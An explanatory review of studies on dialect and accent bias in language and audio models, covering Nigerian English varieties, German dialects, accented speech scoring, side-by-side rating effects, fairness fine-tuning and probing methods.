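If models react to race, they should rate speakers of Nigerian Standard English about as low as AAE speakers, but if they react to prestige, the ratings should be closer to those of SAE speakers. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) explains that earlier work could not separate race from prestige because it compared only SAE and AAE.

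The design separates prestige from distance less well, because Nigerian Standard English is also the closest of the three to SAE. If its speakers got good ratings and the others got bad ones, either prestige or distance could explain the result. Comparing AAE with Pidgin helps a little, since both have low prestige but Pidgin is further from SAE.

Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of four sentences with the same meaning, one in each variety. They gave these to ten open-weight models and measured the probabilities of favourable adjectives, such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", and unfavourable ones, such as "shady" and "unstable". The method adapts matched guise probing to housing. They had the models assess each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, to test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. They chose housing partly because of the telephone audits by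 Baugh and by Massey and Lundy, and partly because companies are already proposing AI tools for rental platforms.

The experiment produced more than half a million scores, but the 260 sentence groups and ten models are a better guide to the strength of the evidence. There are 260 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 31,200 combinations of sentence group, variety, relationship and model, with about 16 scores each. A single sentence therefore contributes about 480 scores across the three relationships and ten models. If one Pidgin sentence sounds ruder than its SAE counterpart, all 480 may be off in the same direction.

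According to Dalhousie News, the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This extends the evidence of covert bias to Nigerian varieties, but it does not by itself show what triggers the bias, since race, prestige and distance could each produce such a pattern. The relevant test is how the models rate Nigerian Standard English relative to AAE, and even those ratings need careful interpretation.

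One difficulty is that Nigerian varieties also indicate nationality. "Corrupt" was among the unfavourable adjectives, and English text about Nigeria contains a great deal about political corruption and email fraud, so a model could associate the word with Nigerians without associating it with Black Americans. A high rating for Nigerian Standard English would be ambiguous too, because a short sentence in it may look just like SAE. The model might then have no cue that the writer is Nigerian or Black, and its rating would not be evidence of how it reacts to race. Asking the model separately where the writer comes from would help settle this.

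A model trained largely on American and British text may also not treat Nigerian Standard English as prestigious. Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in standard English and in Nigerian English, and asked it to rate their professionalism from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions lower scores and described some of their features as "informalities" or "errors". When it rewrote the texts, it replaced Nigerian features with foreign ones. With only four texts, the result may not hold for other writing, but it suggests that a model can treat a variety that sounds educated in Lagos as faulty English. If so, the Nigerian comparison does not hold prestige constant.

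Models may also misunderstand Pidgin. Blessing Ogbuokiri, a computer scientist at Brock University, expects models to put a negative spin on the invitation to "chop", which means "eat" in Pidgin. A model that reads the word as "cut" might well describe the speaker as alarming because it misread the sentence, rather than because of prejudice against the person. Orji says that any difference in the models' responses must come from the dialect because the four sentences mean the same thing, but this holds only if the models also interpret them that way and the translations match in tone. "I want to eat. Come and eat." and "I'm about to eat, come and join me" are both reasonable translations of the Pidgin, but the second sounds warmer.

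### Two tests of German dialects

All the low-prestige varieties in that experiment suggest a Black speaker. To test whether low prestige alone produces bias, researchers need a stigmatised variety whose speakers do not belong to a racial minority. German dialects fit this description. More than 40% of Germans speak one, and people have long associated dialects like Bavarian with peasants and the countryside. The stigma may also lower speakers' pay. Quartz's *Why workers with regional accents make less money* describes a study of 950 people in Germany in which those with strong regional accents earned 20% less than those with a standard accent.

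*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian and Saterland Frisian. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native German speaker corrected the translations. The dialect texts are therefore the originals, whereas Hofmann and colleagues used a program to generate dialect text by adding AAE features to standard English sentences.

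The researchers chose six traits that German speakers associate with dialects in surveys: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, a Llama model adapted to German, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse.

In the *association task*, the model sees a text by Writer A and a text by Writer B, one in dialect and one in standard German. It then gets ten adjectives in random order, five for a trait and five for its opposite, and assigns each to one of the writers. For the trait "uneducated", the score is

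bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean uneducated) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean educated) − 1

Suppose a model gives the dialect writer all five "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and gives the standard writer the other four. The shares are 5/6 and 4/4, so the bias is 0.83. A score of 1 means the model sorted every adjective according to the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means it sorted every adjective against the stereotype.

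The *decision task* is closer to something a user might request. The model writes short profiles of the two writers, for example as job seekers at a careers fair, then recommends one for a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other for a stall hiring farmworkers. In other versions, the writers are buying homes among skyscrapers or open fields, or choosing between a travel agent for international flights and one for local trips. Each decision that fits the stereotype counts as +1, and each that goes against it counts as −1. The bias is the average of these scores, so 0.5 means 75 out of 100 decisions fit the stereotype.

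Bui and colleagues ran both tasks in two ways. They showed each model the texts to measure the effect of using a dialect, and replaced the texts with descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect" to measure the effect of naming one. With ten models and six traits, this gave 120 results for each task.

| | Association task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Results significantly different from zero | 113 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
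| Highest bias when the text was in dialect | 1.00 (uneducated, GPT-5 Mini) | 0.91 (uneducated, GPT-5 Mini) |
| Highest bias when the prompt named the dialect | 0.98 (uneducated, GPT-5 Mini and Gemma 3 12B) | 0.93 (uneducated, Gemma 3 27B) |
| Significant differences between naming and using | 44 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Share of these with higher bias for naming | 70% | 88% |

A bias of 0.91 means that GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the less educated role in about 95 of 100 decisions. The score measures how consistently a model makes this choice, not how strongly it associates dialect with less education. A model with only a slight association would score 1 if it assigned the roles that way every time. The tasks have no option for "both" or "neither", although models could deviate from the instructions and did so in at most 17% of cases.

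Some of the traits also have a basis in fact. Dialect speakers are more common outside German cities, so it is reasonable to guess that the dialect writer, rather than the writer of standard German, lives in the countryside. Nothing similar justifies calling the dialect writer careless, especially when both texts are encyclopedia articles with the same content. Yet Qwen 2.5 72B had a bias of 0.99 for "careless" when given dialect text, which is better evidence of prejudice than the high scores for "rural".

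"Friendly" is the only favourable trait in the set, and the two tasks gave different results for it. In the association task, 14 of the 20 results were significant, and in 9 of those the models assigned the unfriendly adjectives to the dialect speaker, although Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. In the decision task, the models' choices matched the human stereotype. The wording may explain the difference. "Friendly" and "hostile" are plainly good and bad, so a model that generally associates the dialect writer with negative traits would choose "hostile". The decision task offers a choice between a "chatty" and a "distant" colleague, and neither word is strongly negative.

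### Distance from standard German

German dialects differ from the standard in spelling, vocabulary and grammar, so the models could still have been reacting to odd-looking text. Bui and colleagues tested this by giving the models the standard German text alongside a damaged copy. They altered each word with 50% probability, by changing a letter or by deleting, replacing or adding a whole word. For every trait except "friendly", all ten models were more biased against the dialect than against the damaged text. The difference was significant in every model for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the others.

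This control is harsher than the one Hofmann and colleagues used, which changed about a quarter of the words, and it makes it unlikely that distance from standard German explains the whole effect. But the amount of damage may not match the distance of the dialects, since an article in North Frisian can differ from standard German in far more than half its words. The study also allows a comparison of dialects at different distances. Linguists generally class North Frisian and Saterland Frisian as varieties of Frisian, a separate language, while Rhine Franconian is much closer to standard German. If distance were the main trigger, the Frisian texts should have produced a far stronger bias, but the average bias for "careless" ranged only from 0.70 to 0.90 across the seven dialects, and the researchers describe the differences between dialects as small. Scores so near the maximum leave little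 room for a large difference, though, so this comparison is also only moderate evidence.

In the naming condition, the models were given an ordinary English phrase, "writes in Alemannic German dialect", and still associated the writer with a lack of education. Unfamiliar spelling and poor comprehension cannot explain that result. However, naming a dialect may have effects of its own, and a model may respond to the label and to the dialect text for different reasons.

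The surveys behind the six traits also covered Saxon, which people in Germany see as less educated. The experiment did not include Saxon, but the models showed the bias for all seven dialects it tested, including Frisian. The bias seems to reflect a stereotype of dialect speakers in general more than separate stereotypes of each region.

Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. When the models read dialect text, this was true in all 22 significant comparisons in the decision task and in 18 of 20 in the association task. Larger models usually understand dialects better, so they should have been less biased if the bias came from misunderstanding. But a small model that follows instructions badly will make some of its choices almost at random, which moves its bias score towards zero. Part of the increase with size may therefore reflect better instruction-following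 instead of more prejudice.

Using GPT-4o as the translator introduces a confound that the damaged text does not control for. Volunteers wrote the dialect articles, while GPT-4o, which writes very smoothly, produced the standard versions. A reader might judge the writer of the smoother text to be more conscientious in any language. To check this, the researchers could have GPT-4o paraphrase the dialect articles in dialect as well, or use standard German articles written by people. It would also help to have speakers of each dialect check the translations, since a native German speaker may not be able to read Frisian.

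The profiles that models wrote during the decision task show how the bias can enter ordinary text. In the "uneducated" scenarios, most models used words such as "professor", "researcher" and "Dr." more often in profiles of the standard German writer. The most typical words in the dialect writer's profiles were "dialect" and "linguist". The models seem to have treated the dialect as the most important fact about the person, even in a story about looking for work. They were not simply describing dialect writers as ignorant, since "linguist" implies education.

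### The same script in five accents

Speech allows a cleaner comparison than text because speakers with different accents can read exactly the same words, so no translation is needed and grammar can't differ. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented at the language technology conference EMNLP in 2026, had four audio models score the same scripts spoken in five accents. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports that models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests.

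A low score for delivery would be hard to interpret, since an English test may legitimately assess pronunciation. But the models also gave some accents lower scores for content, although the content was identical. The researchers found that models could transcribe the speech accurately and still give it a lower content score, so mishearing alone doesn't explain the difference.

This is possible because an audio model can judge speech without first converting it to text. It turns the sound into embeddings, which represent the speaker's accent and pitch as well as the words, and all of these can influence the score. In an older design, one program transcribes the recording and a separate language model reads only the transcript. If a Nigerian and an American speaker have identical transcripts, the language model cannot treat them differently. Developers who need to score only the content of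 an interview could therefore remove this bias by scoring the transcript, as long as the transcription program works equally well for every accent.

An accurate transcript is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model understood the speaker, because transcription and scoring are separate tasks. A model that transcribes every word correctly might still give some of them less weight when scoring. A question about the content would test understanding more directly. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) includes such a test, with multiple-choice questions read aloud in several accents. The table gives the percentage of English questions that a Voxtral audio model answered correctly, with the options in their original order and in reverse.

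| Voice | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| American woman | 80.50 | 75.75 |
| American man | 79.50 | 77.75 |
| British woman | 80.00 | 74.75 |
| British man | 79.50 | 78.25 |
| Indian woman | 79.25 | 78.25 |
| Indian man | 78.75 | 77.25 |

With the options in their original order, the largest gap between any two voices was 1.75 points. Reversing the options changed results by up to 5.25 points, and in that order the Indian woman's voice tied for the best result. Accent therefore had little effect on how well this model understood the questions. But the English questions did not include Chinese or Nigerian accents, which got the lower scores in the Washington study, so the result is only indirect evidence that understanding and judgement are separate.

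### Synthetic and real voices

Researchers often generate accented speech by computer because it lets them produce any script in any accent at little cost. But a speech generator may produce a more natural American voice than a Nigerian one, and a model might then penalise the Nigerian voice for sounding artificial. This makes the Washington team's check with 52 human speakers important, though that is still only about ten speakers per accent if the groups were equal. Preston found in 1963 that individual speakers could matter more than the language they spoke. Human recordings also differ in microphones, pace and background noise.

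*VIBE* (2026) also tested models for accent bias with real speech, using an archive in which every speaker reads the same paragraph. It then repeated the test on a second collection with 24 speakers, more varied sentences and different first languages. The models with the most accent bias in one collection tended to have the most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This agreement would be unlikely if the bias came from a few unusual voices or one odd paragraph.

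*VIBE* uses a normalised form of *total variation distance*, which compares how often a model gives each possible answer to two groups. The basic distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for each answer. If a model recommends nursing, law and sales to 50%, 30% and 20% of speakers with one accent, and to 40%, 30% and 30% with another, the distance is (10 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 percentage points. This detects any change in the answers but does not show which group got the better advice.

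In the second collection, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. Open-ended advice can vary in more ways than a review of a candidate. The low score for reviews does not necessarily contradict the Washington result on interviews, because the studies used different models and measures, and a small shift in reviews could still consistently disadvantage one accent.

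*VIBE* shows that accents change answers, and *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tests whether they also make the answers worse. It tested three speech models with six English accents and had a language model rate how helpful each response was. LFM2-Audio's answers were rated most helpful for speakers with a Southern British accent and least helpful for those with an Eastern European accent, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the best and worst accent was only 0.14 points. Responses tied on respectfulness in 88% of comparisons.

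The result for Eastern European accents is relevant to the question of race, because most people with these accents are White. It appeared when the language model rated each response separately, but when the model chose the best and worst responses from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The two methods should give similar results if the gap is large, so the disagreement suggests that the effect is small or specific to LFM2-Audio.

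### Whether race has its own effect

The German results are the best evidence that a model can rate a speaker unfavourably without a racial cue. A dialect's low prestige is enough, since the bias appears even when the prompt only names the dialect. The accent study also shows that models can judge people differently even when they recognise the words correctly. Misunderstanding may still explain some low ratings of Pidgin or AAE, but it does not explain dialect bias in general.

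Race may still affect ratings of AAE speakers even if speakers of a low-prestige German dialect receive similar ratings, because similar ratings can have different causes. Results for the German dialect do not show what a model has learned about Black people from American text. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, AAE evoked the stereotype of African Americans more strongly than Appalachian English, which also has low prestige but is spoken mostly by White people. Prestige alone does not easily explain that difference, although a test of general traits like "careless" might have found a smaller one.

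The accents in the Washington study do not resolve this either. Chinese and Nigerian accents differ from American and British ones in the race they suggest but also in prestige and in how foreign they sound to an American. A German or French accent would be a useful comparison because it is foreign but suggests a White speaker and has fairly high prestige in the United States.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, separate race from accent in a different way. They paired the same recording of a native speaker with pictures of different people and asked models that process both sound and images to rate the speaker's proficiency. The voice is constant, so any change in the rating must come from the picture. The results differed between English and Korean, which suggests that a face's effect depends on the language spoken. However, a picture is a much more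 explicit cue than a dialect, and a model that reacts to a Black face may not infer race from "she be running". To find out how much race contributes to dialect bias, researchers could pair AAE, Appalachian English and SAE recordings with the same set of faces. If a White face reduced the penalty for AAE but not the penalty for Appalachian English, the reduction would measure how much of the AAE penalty depends on race.

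## Side-by-side ratings and named dialects

Hofmann and colleagues gave models one tweet at a time, while Bui and colleagues showed them two writers together. An employer could likewise ask a model to score each application separately or to rank them. If the two formats give different results, a test that uses only one may miss much of the bias in the other.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, by Kondapally and colleagues at the University of Southern California, compares the formats using the same 2,019 matched tweet pairs as the *Nature* article. Under four conditions, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity. Each model repeated every rating five times, and the most common score was used.

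| | Dialect not named | Dialect named |
|---|---|---|
| Rated separately | One tweet | One tweet and the name of its dialect |
| Rated side by side | Both tweets of a pair | Both tweets and the names of their dialects |

The rows differ in more than the number of tweets. All the prompts ask about the content of a tweet, but the side-by-side prompts also tell the model to list its scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may encourage it to judge the writers instead of the text. The side-by-side prompt that names the dialects puts the SAE tweet first. Kondapally and colleagues report no test with the order reversed, whereas Bui and colleagues randomised the order of their two writers.

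### Cohen's d and the counterfactual fairness gap

The main measure is *Cohen's d*, which for paired scores is

d = average difference (SAE minus AAE) / standard deviation of the differences

The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Here is an invented example for intelligence.

| Pair | SAE score | AAE score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
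| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive d favours SAE on a good trait like intelligence and AAE on a bad one like rudeness.

If the four differences were 1, 0, 1 and 0, the average would still be 0.5, but d would rise to 0.87 because the differences vary less. Showing a model both tweets at once could therefore raise d without changing the average gap, because the model may apply the scale more consistently.

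Differences in opposite directions also cancel out in d. With differences of 2, −2, 1 and −1, d is 0 although the model never gave a pair equal scores. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also calculate the *counterfactual fairness gap*, which ignores the direction of each difference:

gap = (1/n) × Σ |SAE score − AAE score|

In this example the gap is 1.5. The published gaps are on a normalised scale, not in points on the five-point scale.

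The team treats any gap above zero as evidence of bias, but random variation also produces gaps. Llama gave consistent scores across the five runs for only 5% to 27% of tweets, depending on the trait and dialect, while DeepSeek did so for 53% to 71% of SAE tweets. When the models rated tweets separately, Llama had the largest gaps but mostly weak values of d, as one would expect if much of its gap were noise. The gap between two SAE wordings of the same message would be a useful baseline.

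### Effects by trait and model

When the models rated unlabelled tweets separately, all three favoured SAE on every trait, though Llama's difference for determination was not significant. Most effects were small or medium. In Llama, d was below 0.5 in size for nine of the twelve traits. The effect was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation in all three models, and below 0.2 for determination.

Most of the effects grew when models rated the tweets side by side. DeepSeek changed the most. Its average effect grew by about 52%, and the number of traits with effects above 0.5 rose from eight to eleven. Greater consistency can't fully explain these increases, because the fairness gaps grew too. The scores also moved further apart. In separate ratings, AAE tweets received 1,366 more stupidity scores of 3 than SAE tweets did, and the difference rose to 4,458 in side-by-side ratings.

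The next table gives the average AAE score minus the average SAE score in side-by-side ratings.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsophistication | +1.26 | +0.66 | +1.41 |
| Incoherence | +1.21 | −0.58 | +1.40 |
| Rudeness | +0.78 | +0.37 | +0.58 |
| Stupidity | +0.69 | +0.39 | +0.85 |
| Aggression | +0.34 | | +0.51 |
| Laziness | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Determination | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
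| Calmness | −0.27 | −0.42 | −0.48 |
| Intelligence | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.59 |
| Sophistication | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.95 |
| Politeness | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Articulation | −0.81 | −0.64 | −1.48 |

The cell is blank because of an error in the paper. GPT-4o mini's average aggression score for SAE tweets is given as 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08, but on a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 1.20 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.87. The model's incoherence figures may also be swapped, because according to the paper's text, the model rated SAE tweets lower on negative traits.

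In Llama and DeepSeek, the three largest differences are for unsophistication, incoherence and articulation, which describe writing as much as they describe a person. In one pair from the paper, the AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "its about to go down nite nite". The SAE version adds "is", but it also corrects "up stairs" and "its", adds full stops and changes "nite nite" to "Night night". The AAE tweet scored 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2, while both scored 3 for intelligence. Part of the incoherence score may be a reaction to the spelling and punctuation, which are easier to notice beside the corrected version.

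Kondapally and colleagues did not include a control like Bui and colleagues' damaged texts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models reacted to dialect or to untidy typing. DeepSeek's difference of 0.90 for laziness is harder to justify than its difference for incoherence, although a model could still associate careless spelling with laziness.

Llama 3.1 refused to rate 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets when given them separately, usually citing rules against profiling people, but it refused only 11% of pairs. Its two sets of results therefore cover different tweets, which may partly explain the increase between them. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek almost never refused.

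The team also tested Llama 3 8B and a model the paper lists as Llama 3.2 8B. Both favoured SAE on the same traits, but without dialect labels their side-by-side effects were smaller than Llama 3.1's, and comparison did not consistently increase the bias. The title's claim is therefore well supported for DeepSeek but less so for language models in general.

### Why comparison may increase the difference

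The prompt has the model score one matched tweet "versus" the other. Dialect and spelling are almost the only differences it could base different scores on.

A similar effect appears when models judge other models' answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used 319 pairs in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other only looked better, for instance because of its tone. GPT-4o mini identified the right answer in 78% of cases when it scored the answers separately, but in only 68% when it compared them directly. Stronger models lost less accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 88% to 86%. Of 100 explanations the team read that led to wrong choices, 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the model then chose.

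On ordinary pairs of answers, however, GPT-4o mini did better when it compared them, agreeing with human judges 67% of the time, versus 62% when it scored them separately. Jeong and colleagues suggest having the model assess each answer separately before comparing them, which brought GPT-4o mini back to 78% on the misleading pairs. This method might also reduce dialect bias, but the study did not test dialect.

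These matched pairs are two versions of the same text, whereas real job applications also differ in experience and skills, which are better reasons to prefer one applicant. Dialect could therefore affect rankings less than the pairs suggest. It would probably matter most when two applicants are otherwise nearly equal.

### Naming a dialect and naming a race

In separate ratings, naming the dialect made little overall difference to bias, though DeepSeek and Llama were slightly less biased when it was named. In side-by-side ratings, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini became more biased when the prompt named the dialects. The paper's discussion states that naming increases bias in all models and traits, a claim broader than these results support.

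This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt associations were more favourable than covert ones, but the two studies tested overt bias differently. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed the model no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked the model to rate a tweet written in it. A model may have learned to avoid insulting Black people without learning that AAE is as good a way of writing as SAE.

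The two results are therefore compatible. Bui and colleagues' German results also fit, since naming a dialect usually produced more bias than using it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a person's group with questions that only imply it. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, all eight open-weight models relied on stereotypes more if the group was only implied. Developers appear to have mainly reduced stereotyping of named groups, and their training may not have covered dialect labels. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also found that stating an identity and writing in a dialect affect models' answers differently.

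None of these studies tests the explanation directly. That would require giving the same model the same tweet with no label, with the writer's race, with the dialect, and with both. If the explanation is right, the AAE tweet's scores should improve when the race is named but not when the dialect is.

### Markedness

People usually mention a characteristic when they consider it unusual. American writers have often written "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. Linguists call the form with the extra word *marked*, the default *unmarked*, and the difference *markedness*. In American text, "White" is often unmarked, so a phrase like "a White cartoonist" is rarer than the number of White cartoonists would suggest.

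Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, show how this may distort a test of bias. They inserted the names of six racial groups into neutral descriptions of jobs, such as what a cartoonist does, and had ten models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Every model mislabeled these neutral sentences as positive less often when they were about White people than it did on average across the six groups. In another set of sentences, most models also mislabeled positive or neutral statements about White people as negative unusually often.

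Kohankhaki and colleagues think the models are more likely reacting to an unusual phrase than showing prejudice against White people. They found similar irregularities for the unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, but they call their explanation a hypothesis. Confirming it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that names every group equally often.

The problem could also affect Hofmann and colleagues' overt test. If a model tends to continue "The white person is" with criticism, it is less likely to continue it with "brilliant", which makes the association with Black people look more favourable by comparison. But this cannot easily explain the large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, because both models received the same phrases.

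Few people label ordinary English text as SAE, and text with that label is often about dialects. The label could therefore make a model more sensitive to the difference between the two tweets. Kondapally and colleagues added both labels at once, so their results can't show which one changed the scores.

Suppose a model scores an SAE tweet 3.1 for intelligence and the AAE version 2.8 when neither is labelled, and 3.4 and 2.8 when both are. The gap has doubled, but only because the SAE tweet's score went up. The labels may have increased the model's bias towards SAE without increasing its bias against AAE. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend testing marked and unmarked versions of the same text. For dialects, this would mean adding two conditions, one that labels only the SAE tweet and one that labels only the AAE tweet.

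### Training for equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to give both tweets in each pair the score it had given the SAE tweet when rating tweets separately. This is called *counterfactual fairness fine-tuning*, where "counterfactual" refers to the score the same message would have received in the other dialect. The training took about an hour and adjusted a small set of added weights, leaving the model's original weights unchanged.

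In separate ratings, the training reduced the effect for about half of the traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction lists intelligence, sophistication and articulation among the traits that improved, but its detailed results say that these got worse and that laziness, unsophistication and incoherence improved. The effects have opposite signs for good and bad traits, so the inconsistency may come from misreading the signs.

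In side-by-side ratings, the effect shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. The training used only single tweets, which may be why it carried over so poorly. Adding pairs in both orders to the training data would test this.

The team also tried adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to let dialect influence its evaluation. This reduced some effects, sometimes more than the fine-tuning did, but the results depended on the wording and varied between runs.

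### Whether equal scores are the right target

A model that rates every tweet 3 on every trait has no fairness gap, but its ratings are useless. Researchers therefore also need to check that a trained model still distinguishes a polite message from a rude one within each dialect.

Equal scores are also appropriate only if the tweets say the same thing. If the SAE version leaves out a slur, training the model to rate both versions equally rude teaches it to ignore a real difference in wording. Equal intelligence scores are easier to defend because neither grammar nor slang is evidence of intelligence.

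The training uses the SAE scores as the correct ones. The researchers chose them because they were less negative, and say they do not regard SAE as the norm. But a model may overrate people who write in SAE because it associates SAE with education. In that case, the training would teach it to overrate AAE speakers too, which is fairer than overrating only SAE writers but makes the ratings less accurate.

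A model can also give two versions of a tweet the same score while assigning different probabilities to the possible scores. Before fine-tuning, Llama was typically about 1.9 times as likely to give a low politeness score of 2 to an AAE tweet as to its SAE version. Fine-tuning could bring the most likely scores closer together without removing such differences, and Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave the source of the bias in place.

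After the fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate about 5% of AAE tweets and 3% of SAE tweets, down from around 40% of each. The training examples all contained scores, so the model learned to give them. But a single tweet is weak evidence of whether its writer is stupid or lazy, and for those traits the original model's refusals were arguably better answers than two equal scores.

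## Stereotypes inside a model and in its answers

A model that gives two tweets the same score may still represent their writers differently. Researchers can look for these differences in the model's *internal states*, the embeddings of the tokens at each layer. If they find a stereotype, they still have to show that it changes the output, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything it represents.

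### Linear probes and control tasks

The usual tool for reading a property from internal states is a *linear probe*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs:

1. Run many sentences through the model and save the internal state of each word at that layer.
2. Label each word as a noun or a verb.
3. Fit a classifier that multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. Choose weights that make the sum positive for nouns and negative for verbs.
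4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

The moral direction is also an axis among a model's embeddings, but Schramowski and colleagues found it without giving the calculation any labels.

Even if the probe classifies 97% of new words correctly, the model may not represent nouns and verbs as groups. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word from the model's internal state can memorise the answer.

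Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a classifier can learn them only by memorising words. The *selectivity* of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

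Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network.

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

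Selectivity can also mislead. The random labels in the control task depend only on the word's identity, which internal states usually contain, so a probe that is good at extracting information from internal states may also do well on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and so looked the least selective of those tested, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

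A control task also can't detect a quirk in the real labels. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes probes trained to recognise patients' race from indirect cues, such as their language or country. The probe for White patients pointed to words about Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data.

### One stereotype in four languages

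*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares what a probe can read inside a model with what affects the model's answers. It uses MBBQ, a set of questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about stereotypes based on age, disability, gender, appearance, social class and sexual orientation. MBBQ does not cover race or dialect.

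In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model has to identify who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Llama 3.1 8B chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and answered correctly only in Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama correctly chose the grandson in every language except Dutch, where it still chose the grandfather.

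The team trained linear probes on Llama, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to texts with evidence against the stereotype, and trained the probes to tell the two versions apart. The average F1 score peaked in the middle layers, at 0.845 for Llama (layer 15 of 32), 0.894 for Qwen and 0.899 for Gemma, where chance is about 0.5. Scores varied more between categories than between languages, so the strength of a stereotype's internal traces does not obviously explain why Llama's answers differ between Dutch and English.

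The probe may not have detected stereotypes, though. In these texts the stereotyped answer is also wrong, so the probe may have learned to recognise answers that contradict the evidence. It may also have learned that "grandfather" tends to be the stereotyped answer in questions about phones.

The controls do not settle this. The paper cites Hewitt and Liang's method, but its reported control results come from probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored 0.494 to 0.498. Shuffling removes any pattern that could carry over to new examples, so a probe should score at chance even if it is good at memorising words. Hewitt and Liang's control can expose memorisation because its labels are fixed, so memorising words improves the probe's score.

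### Where the answer takes shape

To find which layers affect the answer, the team used *attribution patching*. It estimates what would happen if a researcher copied the internal state from one run of the model into another. One input leads to the correct answer (the clean run) and the other to a stereotyped or uncertain one (the corrupted run). The estimate for a layer is

effect ≈ gradient · (clean state − corrupted state)

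The gradient measures how much the correct answer's lead would change if each number in the state rose slightly. Suppose the clean state is (2, 1), the corrupted state is (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The clean state minus the corrupted state is (1, −2), so copying in the clean state should increase the lead by an estimated 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.3.

In all three models, the estimated effect was greatest at the last layer. The probe had already peaked by 36% of the model's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama. The layer where a stereotype is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where a change would most affect the answer.

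This gap may have little to do with stereotypes. The last layer feeds directly into the answer, so its state could have the largest estimated effect whatever the question. The probe was also applied to texts that already included an answer, while the patching test measured how the model chose one. Running both tests on questions without a stereotype, such as who was holding the phone, would show whether the gap is specific to stereotypes.

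### Switching off features

A probe finds only a correlation. If a model's internal states differ between two answers, the difference may help cause the model's choice, or it may be a side effect of something else that does. An intervention changes the internal state but keeps the prompt the same, so if the answer changes, the altered state must have caused the change.

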